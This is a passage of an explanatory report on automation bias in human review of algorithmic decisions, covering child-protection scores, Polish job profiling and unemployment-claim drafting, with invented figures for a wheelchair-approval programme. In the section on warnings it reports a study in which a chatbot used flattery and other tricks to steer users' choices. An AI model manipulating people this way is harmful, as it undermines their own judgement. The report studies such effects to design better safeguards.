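Selten and colleagues conclude that automation bias seems less of a risk among front-line officials than in fields such as aviation, and that officials are more prone to favour advice they already agree with. Their results support the second conclusion. The first is less certain because they left the group that received no advice out of their analysis. Without that group, there is no way to tell whether officers who followed the advice would have gone to the same place anyway.

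Selective adherence, which means following recommendations more readily when they match one's existing beliefs, could do a lot of harm in a review of assistive technology without being noticed. Suppose a reviewer thinks that people with chronic pain exaggerate. She might question a recommendation to approve a powered wheelchair for such an applicant, but accept a refusal after a glance at the file. If she often overrides the tool in other cases, her overall override rate would still look healthy. To find the problem, the agency would have to compare how often she overrides correct and incorrect recommendations for different groups of applicants.

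### Undue distrust, and advice from language models

Reviewers can also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats this as the opposite of automation bias and notes that the type of task and the level of automation indicate which is likely to dominate. It also reports that complex tasks and time pressure may lead people to rely too much on the tool, so a reviewer with nine minutes to judge a complicated file may be more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

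People's opinions of a tool poorly predict how they use it. The students in Skitka's flight simulator believed the tool gave correct directions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong directions. Zerilli and colleagues found a similar mismatch in research on public officials, some of whom use algorithms they have misgivings about while others ignore algorithms they trust. If an agency surveys its reviewers and finds that they are sceptical of the tool, that is weak evidence that they will reject its wrong recommendations.

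Language models may make wrong advice more convincing by presenting it fluently and confidently. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible, but none of the studies it identified tested it directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

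The trial suggests that the older findings also apply to language models, at least in medicine. It does not show whether language models are worse than other tools. To test that, researchers would have to give some reviewers a bare "refuse" and others the same wrong refusal with a page of well-written reasons. The Dutch police study weakly suggests that reasons may matter less than expected, since its explanations did not significantly increase trust, but these were only a sentence or two long. A full draft ruling, like those the tool in Nevada writes for unemployment appeals, could have a much stronger effect because a reviewer who disagrees has to argue against it.

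### Why missed errors do not measure the bias

Reviewers also make mistakes without the tool, so the number of tool errors they miss does not measure automation bias. The invented assistive-technology programme shows how to work out the difference. All the figures in this example are invented, and the reviewers' success rates differ from those in the earlier example on overrides.

Of the tool's 3,000 recommended refusals, 450 are wrong. When the tool is right, reviewers who don't see its recommendation decide 85% of cases correctly, and those who see it decide 98% correctly. When the tool is wrong, reviewers are right in 70% of cases without the recommendation and 40% with it.

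| Who decides | Right where the tool is right | Right where the tool is wrong | All correct decisions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 2,550 | 0 | 2,550 | 85.0% |
| Reviewer without the tool | 2,168 | 315 | 2,483 | 82.8% |
| Reviewer with the tool | 2,499 | 180 | 2,679 | 89.3% |

In this invented programme, reviewers who use the tool miss 270 of its 450 errors, or 60%. Without the tool, they would have got 135 of the same 450 cases wrong, or 30%. The automation bias is the difference of 30 percentage points, which accounts for half of the missed errors. Counting every missed error as bias would therefore overstate it here, but the share of missed errors can also make bias look smaller than it is. If the tool's errors were so obvious that people alone would catch nearly all of them, missing even 20% would be a sign of considerable bias.

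Despite the bias, reviewers in the invented programme do better with the tool than without it, and better than the tool does alone. Most of its recommended refusals are right, and reviewers gain 13 percentage points on those cases. This depends on how often the tool is wrong. Let *e* be the share of wrong recommendations. The two kinds of review are equally accurate when

0.98(1 − *e*) + 0.40*e* = 0.85(1 − *e*) + 0.70*e*

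This simplifies to 0.13(1 − *e*) = 0.30*e*, so *e* = 0.13/0.43, or about 30%. If more than about 30% of the recommended refusals were wrong, the reviewers would make fewer mistakes without the tool.

The same calculation can be done with real figures from Skitka's flight simulator. The tool improved the students' responses by about 13 percentage points on events where it was right, and worsened them by about 52 points on events where it was wrong. It was wrong or silent on 12% of events, and the break-even point would have been about 20%. Like the break-even point for the invented programme, this one assumes that people would treat a worse tool in the same way, but the students might well have noticed its failures and begun to ignore it.

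Review can also add very little to a good tool. Suppose the invented programme's reviewers handled the 7,000 recommended approvals as they do the refusals, correcting 40% of wrong recommendations and overturning 2% of right ones. In 3,500 hours of work, they would correct 140 wrongful approvals and create 133 wrongful refusals. The programme would make seven fewer errors, but the reviews would quite possibly cause more harm than they prevented.

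The share of correct decisions hides a similar trade-off among the 3,000 cases where the tool recommends refusal. With the tool, the invented programme's reviewers wrongly refuse 270 people and wrongly approve 51. Without it, they would wrongly refuse 135 and wrongly approve about 383. Using the tool therefore doubles the wrongful refusals but prevents about 330 wrongful approvals. On these invented figures, an agency that considers a wrongful refusal more than about two and a half times as harmful as a wrongful approval should have its reviewers decide without the tool, even though they would make more errors overall.

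## What studies of agencies show about staff and algorithms

An agency's records seldom show whether its reviewers catch a tool's errors, because nobody knows which results were wrong. Researchers were able to study this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, because of a software fault. The county uses a tool to score reports of child abuse and neglect, and the fault made it display some scores that its model would not have produced from correct data.

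### Child-protection staff and risk scores

Staff at a county child welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the children's risk from hundreds of items in public records. If the model scores a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker who wants to close the case needs a supervisor's approval. A fault caused some database queries to return zeros wrongly, so the calculation could miss a family's earlier contact with child welfare services.

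*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* covers 11,802 hotline calls from 2015 to 2017. The researchers recalculated the scores with correct data, then compared cases for which workers had seen similar scores. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. If they had followed the displayed score blindly, the two rates would have been the same. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the hotline workers seem to have chosen well.

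The workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those the fault had wrongly labelled mandatory. The 57% does not measure automation bias, since they would have investigated some of those families anyway. Below the highest scores, they treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones. Overall, they investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool was introduced.

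Besides the score, the workers knew what the caller had said, which the tool did not use, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers think all of this helped, but they could not test it because they were studying past decisions.

The workers may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores, since someone who reads the family's history and gives the score little weight would produce much the same pattern. The "correct" score is also only what the model would have displayed with the right data, and many of the displayed scores were close to it. The study therefore shows that staff can make up for data missing from a tool, but not that they can tell when a properly working model has misjudged a family.

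In a large Colorado county, staff also used a score without following it closely, and children may have been safer as a result. Grimon and Mills (2026) report in *Better Together?* on a randomised trial with 4,681 children that ran for 17 months from November 2020. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random set of households, they could consult a score that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with the service, which workers could look up themselves, and did not take account of the new allegation. Teams did not have to use the score, but they did in at least 73% of cases.

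Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer injury admissions in hospital records, about 3.4 fewer per 100 children. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell slightly, and that result just met the threshold. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. These findings are promising, but they need to be replicated before an agency relies on them.

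The teams chose better which cases to investigate when they had the tool. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when the team did not have it. The teams did not achieve this by investigating more children with high scores. They investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, and high-scoring children were about as likely to be investigated as low-scoring ones. The teams had good reasons to depart from the predictions. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and a long history does not justify one if the new allegation falls short of the legal standard. Many high-scoring children had also been investigated recently.

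Grimon and Mills suggest that the score spared workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Consistent with this, meeting notes included family structure and timing slightly more often when the tool was available, and the benefits were concentrated in cases that took a long discussion or left the team uncertain. However, they cannot rule out that seeing any number reminded teams to think about the family's past. If so, a simple checklist might have worked as well.

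The tool may also have corrected a racial bias in staff decisions. Black children with below-average risk scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores when staff worked without the tool, but the rates were about the same when staff used it. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

### Comparing staff with a tool working alone

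The law did not allow a trial group in which the algorithm decided by itself, so Grimon and Mills simulated one. They ranked the children who had gone through the process without the tool by risk score and assumed that an automated system would investigate the top 30%. Where the system and the staff would have made the same choice, the hospital records already showed what happened to the child. For the remaining children, they made two assumptions:

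1. If staff investigated a child but the algorithm would not have, the child would have been no worse off without the investigation.
2. If the algorithm would have investigated a child but staff did not, the investigation would have reduced harm by some amount, which they varied over a wide range.

The first assumption favors the algorithm. Even so, assuming realistic values for the benefit of an investigation, children did slightly better under staff who had the tool than under the simulated system, though the difference was not statistically significant. The simulated system would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did, without reducing harm to those groups more than staff did.

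This is a reasonable argument against handing these decisions to this particular algorithm. It is a weaker argument against automation in general, because the score was never meant to decide cases and leaves out the allegation that prompted the call. A system built to decide cases would presumably use that allegation and might do better.

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues at Stanford (2026) tested a tool's unedited work, though on a smaller task. They worked with Colorado's labour department on unemployment claims from people who had quit their jobs. When a claimant and an employer give conflicting or incomplete accounts, an adjudicator writes to them with further questions. The tool used a language model to suggest topics and draft those questions.

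Eight adjudicators wrote questions for 200 old claims, switching each week between working with the tool and without it. Six members of the department's quality staff then compared the questions without knowing who or what had written them. The tool saved an average of four seconds, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and made no significant difference to quality. Adjudicators asked slightly more questions when using it (4.3 instead of 3.8). All eight still called it useful, and half thought it saved time.

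The quality staff preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the questions the department had originally sent, by 54% to 31%. But they also preferred what the adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial to the original questions, by 56% to 26%. During the trial, the adjudicators had no backlog, saw each claim on one screen and knew that researchers were studying them. They may also have been more skilled than average, since the department selected them. An agency that compares a new tool with its old files risks crediting the tool with improvements that staff could make on their own under better conditions.

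Magesh and colleagues found little sign of automation bias. Adjudicators used 22% of the drafts unedited and almost never discarded one, and the quality staff clearly preferred the edited versions to the tool's originals. This is encouraging, but an adjudicator can improve the wording of five questions without noticing that the draft leaves out a sixth. The trial included no planted errors, so it did not test whether adjudicators would catch them, and nobody in it decided whether a claimant qualified. It also used a small model that could run inside the department's secure system, and a more capable model might give different results.

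Two adjudicators whose unaided work had been weaker than their colleagues' said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. The quality staff strongly preferred the questions these two wrote with its help. Two people are too few to show that such tools make adjudicators more consistent, but the idea would be worth testing with newly hired staff.

### Overrides in Polish job centres

Staff in Poland's job centres hardly ever overrode the tool that, from 2014, sorted unemployed people into three profiles. The tool used 24 pieces of information from registration and an interview, and the profile determined what help a person could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, about two thirds of people fell into the second profile, which gave access to the widest range of support. About 30% fell into the third, for people facing serious difficulties such as disability, chronic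 disease or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* adds that nobody could appeal against their profile.

Job centre clerks could accept or reject the profiling result, so every decision formally had a human reviewer. Early statistics showed that clerks changed just under 1 in 100 results. AlgorithmWatch reports that they mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. They do not appear to have trusted the tool much. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The government decided to abolish the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled against the way the government had specified the data.

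If reviewers in the invented assistive-technology programme overrode 1% of its 3,000 recommended refusals, they would change 30 decisions. Even if every override were correct, 420 of the 450 wrongful refusals would stand. Nobody knows how many of the Polish profiles were wrong, so nobody can tell from the override rate there how many errors clerks missed.

The recorded rate may also understate how often clerks disagreed with the algorithm. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who were critical of the algorithm rarely corrected it. One reason they found was that some staff worked around it without openly changing its result. Clerks could have done this when interviewing people, because they had to match each person's description of their main obstacle to work with one of 22 set answers.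 Choosing a different answer might produce a different profile, which would still be counted as agreement in the statistics. Australian aged care assessors, who cannot override their tool at all, face a similar temptation.

### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things, so their percentages are not comparable. But staff's working conditions suggest some reasons why they relied on their own judgement in some places and accepted the tool's result in others.

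| Setting | Information beyond the tool's data | Time | Cost of disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County hotline | The call and correct family records | Enough to consult the records | A supervisor's approval to close a flagged case |
| Colorado child protection | The new allegation | A team discussion of each case | None reported |
| Polish job centres | A conversation with the jobseeker | Too little, according to staff | Possible trouble with supervisors |
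| Colorado unemployment trial | None, apart from experience | No backlog | None, since staff were editing a draft |

Independent information is probably necessary for catching many errors, but it wasn't sufficient in Poland. Clerks there met jobseekers in person and could have learned things that the 24 data points left out. But they lacked time to think about the answer and confidence that a supervisor would support a change, so this information had little effect on the recorded result.

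How hard it is for staff to disagree with an algorithm depends on more than whether they need a supervisor's approval. Allegheny's workers needed approval to close a flagged case, yet they left about a third of those cases uninvestigated. Polish clerks could reject a profile directly but almost never did. Asking for approval may even protect workers, because the supervisor then shares responsibility for a decision they would otherwise have to defend alone.

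Staff also face more risk from some kinds of disagreement with a tool than from others. Allegheny's workers corrected underestimates more reliably than overestimates. The need for approval cannot fully explain this, because they also failed to correct overestimates in the middle range, where they needed no approval. Workers probably fear investigating a family unnecessarily less than closing the file on a child who is later hurt. In a wheelchair programme, fear of blame might instead make reviewers worst at correcting wrongful refusals. A reviewer who overrides a refusal commits the agency's money and may have to justify it, while one who confirms the refusal can point to the tool.

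Some errors are also much easier to see than others. When Allegheny's tool missed part of a family's history, anyone who opened the records could see that history. The Polish clerks had no record to check against, because how far someone is from finding work is a matter of judgement. A reviewer of wheelchair applications can easily see that a tool has missed a therapist's report in the file, but cannot easily see that it has wrongly estimated how much help someone needs.

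Two other studies support looking beyond the individual reviewer. *How context matters* (2025), also about the Polish algorithm, argues that research has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected the effects of policy, organisation, professional standards and technology. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues spent eight months at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest, attending 55 meetings and interviewing 20 people about four algorithms in daily use. They concluded that relying too heavily on algorithms to serve the agency's procedures can undermine professional judgement, but that algorithms can assist that judgement if the procedures support their use. Neither study shows how many errors each condition causes. That would take a trial in which an agency changed one condition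 at a time, for example by giving some reviewers more time but the same files.

### Applying the findings to assistive technology

None of these studies is about assistive technology. No published field study appears to measure how often reviewers catch a tool's wrongful refusals of wheelchairs, speech devices or screen readers, or whether disabled people get better decisions when staff use such a tool. The Polish case comes closest in one respect, because the result determined what help people could get and many of those who lost out were disabled. But it concerned employment support, and nobody measured the tool's accuracy against people's actual needs.

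The child-protection studies concern decisions about how to use limited capacity. An agency that can investigate only 30% of children has to choose among them, and a risk score can help it choose better. Eligibility decisions are different because someone who meets the criteria for a wheelchair should normally get one regardless of how many other people qualify. The improvement in Colorado came from investigating different children without investigating more of them, so an eligibility programme should not expect the same benefit unless it also has to decide who gets equipment first.

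Eligibility reviewers may also be more prone to automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that most research on this bias concerns diagnostic tasks, which have a correct answer that people could in principle know, while research on distrust of algorithms mostly concerns predictions. Judging whether an applicant can push a manual wheelchair today is closer to diagnosis than predicting whether a child will be in foster care in two years. On the other hand, a reviewer can check a present fact but not a future outcome.

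The finding most likely to apply to eligibility review is that staff need information that the tool lacks. Colorado's agency limited the tool's data partly to remind workers that their own expertise mattered. Many reviewers never meet the applicant and have only the file that the tool has already processed. Eligibility reviewers are comparable to Allegheny's workers only if they read the original documents and can ask for more, so an agency should not cite the Allegheny results to defend a review in which staff see only a summary.

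When an agency finds a fault in its tool, it can get direct evidence about its own reviewers. It should recalculate the affected recommendations to see which were wrong, then compare how often reviewers overrode the wrong ones and the right ones. Suppose the invented programme discovers that its tool ignored therapists' reports for three months and wrongly recommended 60 refusals. If reviewers overrode 36 of those (60%) but only 4% of the correct refusals, they were probably reading the reports, whereas if they overrode about 4% of both, they probably weren't. These figures are also invented, but a real agency could make the comparison from its own records at little cost, provided it saved what the tool originally showed.

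## Designing the review so that reviewers think for themselves

When Allegheny County's tool displayed a wrong score, hotline workers could still rely on the caller's account and the family's records. An agency can give its reviewers a similar advantage by controlling what they see, the order in which they see it, and how much time they have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends having reviewers make their own judgement before seeing the tool's, asking them for reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree, and keeping workloads manageable. These measures are sensible, but it presents them as known remedies, and the evidence is weaker than that. Most of the experiments used online volunteers on tasks very different from eligibility decisions, and some recent experiments found no benefit.

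### The file, the summary or a flag

An agency first has to choose what appears when a reviewer opens a case. A summary is quicker to read than the file, but it can shape how the reviewer reads everything after it. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 278 people who judged four products on Amazon. Participants read an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in random order, and rated the product after each. The researchers had reversed the meaning of some summaries, so the two sources could conflict.

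The summary influenced people more when they read it before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either order, and they could change an opinion formed from the summary, whereas the summary could not change one formed from the reviews. Participants said the reviews helped them more, and often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them. They were judging a dog leash, which is very different from judging a disabled person's needs, but the result supports showing reviewers the original documents first and any summary afterwards.

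A summary is most dangerous when the tool that writes it also recommends the decision. If the tool overlooks a therapist's report, neither the summary nor the recommendation will reflect it, and the reviewer may take their agreement as confirmation. A plain index of the documents, with their dates and authors, saves some reading time without interpreting anything. The agency should build the index from its upload records instead of generating it with the tool. Reviewers given the full file may still skim it if it is long, even with an index.

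The agency can also replace the recommendation with a flag that describes something in the file. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Biased recommendations swayed both groups, but descriptive flags did not. In a wheelchair case, a flag might read "two reports disagree about arm strength". The reviewer then has to work out what the disagreement means, whereas she could simply accept a recommendation to refuse. Flags do not prevent errors of omission, though.

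### Deciding before the recommendation appears

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of making people think before relying on an AI's suggestion. The approach, called "cognitive forcing", comes from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis interrupt a doctor's quick judgement. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

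The table shows how people did at identifying the ingredient when the AI was wrong.

| What participants had | Followed the wrong suggestion | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 64% | 8% |
| One of the three forcing measures | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | No suggestion to follow | 49% |

Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, but people without the AI still did much better on those meals. Across all meals, forcing made almost no difference (57% correct, compared with 56%). The averages imply that people became a little worse at accepting correct suggestions. Their success on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. The three measures did about equally well, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than waiting.

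People gave the worst ratings to the designs that best protected them from automation bias. Forcing people to think for themselves also helped those who enjoy mental effort more than it helped those who don't, which is a drawback for an agency that wants to help its least attentive reviewers.

Recent results are mixed. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on predicting diabetes in which guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing did not reduce the effect of biased AI advice on decisions about mental health emergencies. *Who Does What?*, which examines the roles people give language models in decisions, cites findings that forcing can worsen automation bias.

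*AI Watchdog* also found that warning people about manipulation and making them write a reply to the warning was not detectably better than no protection. Its 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used flattery and other tricks to steer them. Without protection, they followed the steered advice 71.7% of the time. A warning alone, shown at the moment of the trick, reduced this to 53.7%. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the warning with a written reply. Writing a reply to a warning is also different from judging a case before seeing any advice.

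Recording a first judgement still seems worthwhile for refusals, where a missed error can leave someone without a wheelchair. The assistive-technology programme, whose figures are all invented, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a first judgement adds five minutes to the review of each of the 3,000 recommended refusals, raises the share of wrong refusals that reviewers correct from 40% to 60%, and lowers the share of right ones they confirm from 98% to 96%. Review then takes 250 more hours, and the programme makes 90 fewer wrongful refusals and 51 more wrongful approvals.

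When this measure fails, it is usually because reviewers have learned to enter anything to get to the next screen. Asking them to answer each criterion separately and cite the page that supports each answer makes this harder. Letting reviewers choose which cases get a first judgement is risky. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

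### Explanations and confidence scores

The agency has to decide how much the tool should show beyond its result once the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Buçinca and colleagues point out that explanations expose faulty reasoning only if people examine each one, which takes effort. People seem instead to form a general impression of how competent the tool is, and simply seeing an explanation can improve that impression. They then accept more of the tool's advice, whether it is right or wrong.

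Wrong explanations can also be hard to spot. Suppose a tool recommends a manual wheelchair because the applicant has normal grip strength and no diagnosis affecting her arms. Both statements may be true, but the tool wrongly left out the therapist's report, and the explanation doesn't show the omission. *Who Does What?* cites a finding by Steyvers and colleagues that explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers were.

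Explanations are not always harmful. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so an explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking easier. A link from each criterion to the page the tool relied on would do this, but a paragraph of general reasons would mostly give the reviewer more to read.

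*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that even forcing designs usually explain only the machine's decision. An agency could meet this objection by showing reviewers the evidence for and against both the powered and the manual wheelchair. This takes longer to read, and the tool may still leave out the most important document, so reviewers also need the case file.

A confidence score is easier to display, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite a study of house prices in which it helped people trust a model more appropriately. In the meal experiment, one group saw a percentage whenever the AI's confidence was low, and did no better than people who saw only the explanation. An agency that has checked its tool's scores against past errors could show reviewers the scores, but only after they have made their own first judgement.

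### Reasons for agreeing and for overriding

Many systems let a reviewer confirm a result with one click but require a form to change it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a version of this with 2,784 people. Participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to correct them.

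People who had to enter the right figure let more of the AI's errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. Making overrides more work therefore shifts errors from one kind to the other. In a wheelchair programme, it would probably lead to more wrongful refusals and fewer wrongful approvals, which is worse if refusals do more harm.

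Requiring reviewers to give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the automated assessment evens out the effort, but reasons for agreement can become a formality. "I agree with the assessment" takes seconds to write and doesn't show that the reviewer checked anything. A better question is "Which document shows that the applicant can use a manual wheelchair all day?", because the reviewer has to look through the evidence to answer it. The tool should not fill in the answer.

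Zerilli and colleagues would go much further and bar people from changing software's output on tasks that it does substantially better than people. That is reasonable for arithmetic. If the tool compares the width of a doorway with the width of a chair, the reviewer does not need to redo the subtraction, but she must be able to correct the measurements.

### A second reviewer, and time for the first

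Having a second person confirm the first person's decision adds less than it seems to. In Skitka's flight simulator study, pairs did no better than individuals. A second reviewer who sees both the recommendation and her colleague's agreement has two reasons to stop looking for errors.

The assistive-technology programme, whose figures are all invented, illustrates how much independence matters. Reviewers who see the tool's recommendation miss 60% of its wrong refusals, while those who don't see it miss 30%. Suppose two reviewers who see the recommendation check every refusal, and either can override it. If their mistakes were completely unrelated, 36% of the wrong refusals, or 162, would get past both of them. One reviewer working without the recommendation would miss 135, though she would also approve more people who do not meet the criteria.

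A second reviewer is most useful when she works from the file alone, on cases with a specific reason for doubt. One such reason is that the first reviewer favoured approval until she saw the tool's refusal, since she may have learned something from it or simply given in.

These measures all take time. The next table adds up that time for the invented programme, assuming a tenth of refusals go to a second reviewer. The table's figures are also invented.

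| Part of the review | Time | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and deciding 3,000 refusals | 30 minutes each | 1,500 |
| Recording a first judgement | 5 minutes each | 250 |
| Giving reasons for the final decision | 2 minutes each | 100 |
| Second review of 300 refusals | 30 minutes each | 150 |
| Total | | 2,000 |

If the programme adds the measures but still has only 1,500 hours, the time for reading and deciding a case falls from 30 minutes to 20, and reviewers spend more of their day showing that they thought about each case. An agency that can't pay for the extra 500 hours should probably drop the second review before it cuts the reading time.

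The evidence does not clearly show that reviewers do better when they take more time. In the emissions experiment, people's total time had almost no correlation with accuracy before adjusting for other differences. After adjusting, Beck and colleagues found that people who took longer missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. Slow reviewers may just be careful people, so this does not show what would happen if an agency gave everyone more time.

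A target for closed cases gives reviewers a reason to confirm a refusal rather than ask for a missing report, because asking keeps the case open. Managers should count a justified request for evidence as completed work, and separately track how long applicants wait, so that reviewers don't use requests to postpone difficult decisions.

### Training on the tool's known errors

General warnings about AI error do little to stop people from following an AI's mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of cells with help from a simulated AI that consistently got one type of image wrong. On those images, people who had been warned that the AI could make mistakes were wrong 32% of the time, compared with 35% for people who hadn't been warned and 4% for people working without the AI. The warning helped more in a later phase that tested whether people had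 picked up the AI's mistake, where the error rate was 15% with the warning and 24% without it.

Seeing errors early did not make people more alert either. Beck and colleagues showed some participants three wrong figures at the start, but this group did no better on the remaining seven tables than those who started with three correct figures. Showing reviewers the tool's mistakes once, on a training day, is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them more alert.

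The kinds of errors participants missed are more useful for planning the training. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required applying the task's rules, even though they had completed a tutorial and the rules were on every screen. Wheelchair reviewers may similarly notice a wrong date of birth but miss that the tool treated normal grip strength as proof that someone can push a chair all day. They should practise on old cases where the tool misapplied a criterion, and find out afterwards what they missed. None of these experiments tested that kind of practice, so the agency should check whether it works.

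Warnings may also work better during a review than before it. In *AI Watchdog*, a warning during the conversation reduced how often people followed the chatbot's steered advice, but a briefing beforehand did not clearly do so. If an agency knows that its tool underrates fatigue, it can display a warning whenever fatigue appears in the file, until someone fixes the tool. It should limit such warnings to a few well-understood faults, because people who see one on every case will stop reading them. *Who Does What?* notes the same "alert fatigue" among physicians.

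### How managers treat overrides

A manager can undo careful design by treating every override as a mistake, as Polish job centre clerks feared. Override quotas are also a poor idea. In the invented programme, 15% of recommended refusals are wrong, so a manager might expect each reviewer to override about 15% of them. A reviewer who met that target by picking cases at random would correct about 68 wrongful refusals and create about 382 wrongful approvals.

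Bonuses for accuracy don't reliably help. In the emissions experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75. But in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying people for accuracy made them more willing to override the AI and improved their results. Even a generous bonus requires a reliable measure of accuracy, and how often reviewers override the system is not a reliable measure.

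Managers should also be careful about treating sceptics as difficult. In the emissions experiment, people with a lower opinion of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. An experienced reviewer who keeps objecting to the tool may be wrong about some cases but still be the person most likely to find its next fault. Her manager should discuss with her the evidence in individual cases and tell her what happened after she reported faults. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban likewise recommend structured feedback, along with adequate resources and interfaces that staff can understand.

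### One wheelchair refusal from start to finish

The following procedure is for the invented assistive-technology programme, and the applicant is invented too. She has multiple sclerosis and has asked for a powered wheelchair. The tool recommends a manual one, which counts as a refusal because it is less than she asked for. The reviewer sees five screens and cannot open the recommendation until the fourth.

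| Screen | What it shows | What the reviewer answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Documents | An index of required documents, with any gaps marked | Is everything here and readable? If not, who can supply it? |
| 2. Evidence | The original documents | Is each criterion met, not met or unclear? Which page shows this? |
| 3. First judgement | Her own answers | What would you award, and why? |
| 4. Recommendation | The tool's result and the page behind each of its answers | Where do you disagree? Has either of you missed a document? |
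| 5. Decision | Both sets of answers | What is your decision? If you changed your mind, what evidence changed it? |

The first screen shows that the therapist's report is missing, so the refusal should stop there. The software disables "refuse" and "award less" until the report arrives, but still lets the reviewer approve the chair if the other documents establish the need. It checks for the report by comparing the index with a fixed list, so it does not rely on the tool or the reviewer to detect the gap.

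The stop has to come before the recommendation, because advice makes people reluctant to admit that they don't know. In the experiments on "I don't know" answers, people gave that answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% with it. With money at stake, the figures were 39% and 7%. A reviewer who had already seen "manual wheelchair" might decide that the doctor's note was enough.

The reviewer asks the therapist for the report and tells the applicant what is missing. The case stays open as incomplete, because the applicant should not lose a wheelchair over someone else's late paperwork. If nothing arrives within ten working days, the reviewer phones the therapist, and if there is no report to send, the programme arranges an assessment.

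The report arrives six days later, and the programme runs the tool again with the complete file. On the second screen, the reviewer finds a doctor's note recording normal grip strength. The therapist writes that the applicant can push a manual chair for about ten metres in the morning but not at all by evening. One question is "Can the applicant push a well-fitted manual wheelchair around her home throughout a typical day?" The reviewer answers no and cites page three of the therapist's report. On the next screen, she records that she would award a powered chair, and the software locks that answer.

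The fourth screen shows that the tool still recommends a manual chair. Its answer to the same question is yes, with a link to the doctor's note. The note describes the strength of the applicant's grip, but not how long she can keep pushing. The reviewer overrides the recommendation on the last screen and gives that as the reason. If the chair costs more than the programme's limit, the case then goes to a senior officer.

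If the first reviewer had switched to the manual chair after seeing the tool's recommendation, the case would have gone to a second reviewer, who would have completed the first three screens without seeing either answer. If the two reviewers had disagreed, they would have discussed the evidence and, if necessary, phoned the applicant before anyone refused her the powered chair.

The reviewer's reason also goes to the staff who maintain the tool. They search for other applicants with fatigue whom the tool judged by grip strength, and reopen any refusals they find.

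## Reviewing decisions on educational accommodations

The wheelchair procedure relied on a single reviewer working mostly from documents. In American public schools, federal law assigns similar decisions, about educational accommodations, to a group that includes people who know the student. Accommodations are changes to teaching or testing, such as extra time or permission to eat in class, that give a disabled student equal access. Teachers increasingly use language models to draft the plans that list these accommodations, and the group can either check the draft against what its members know about the student or sign it without checking.

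### Who decides in schools and colleges

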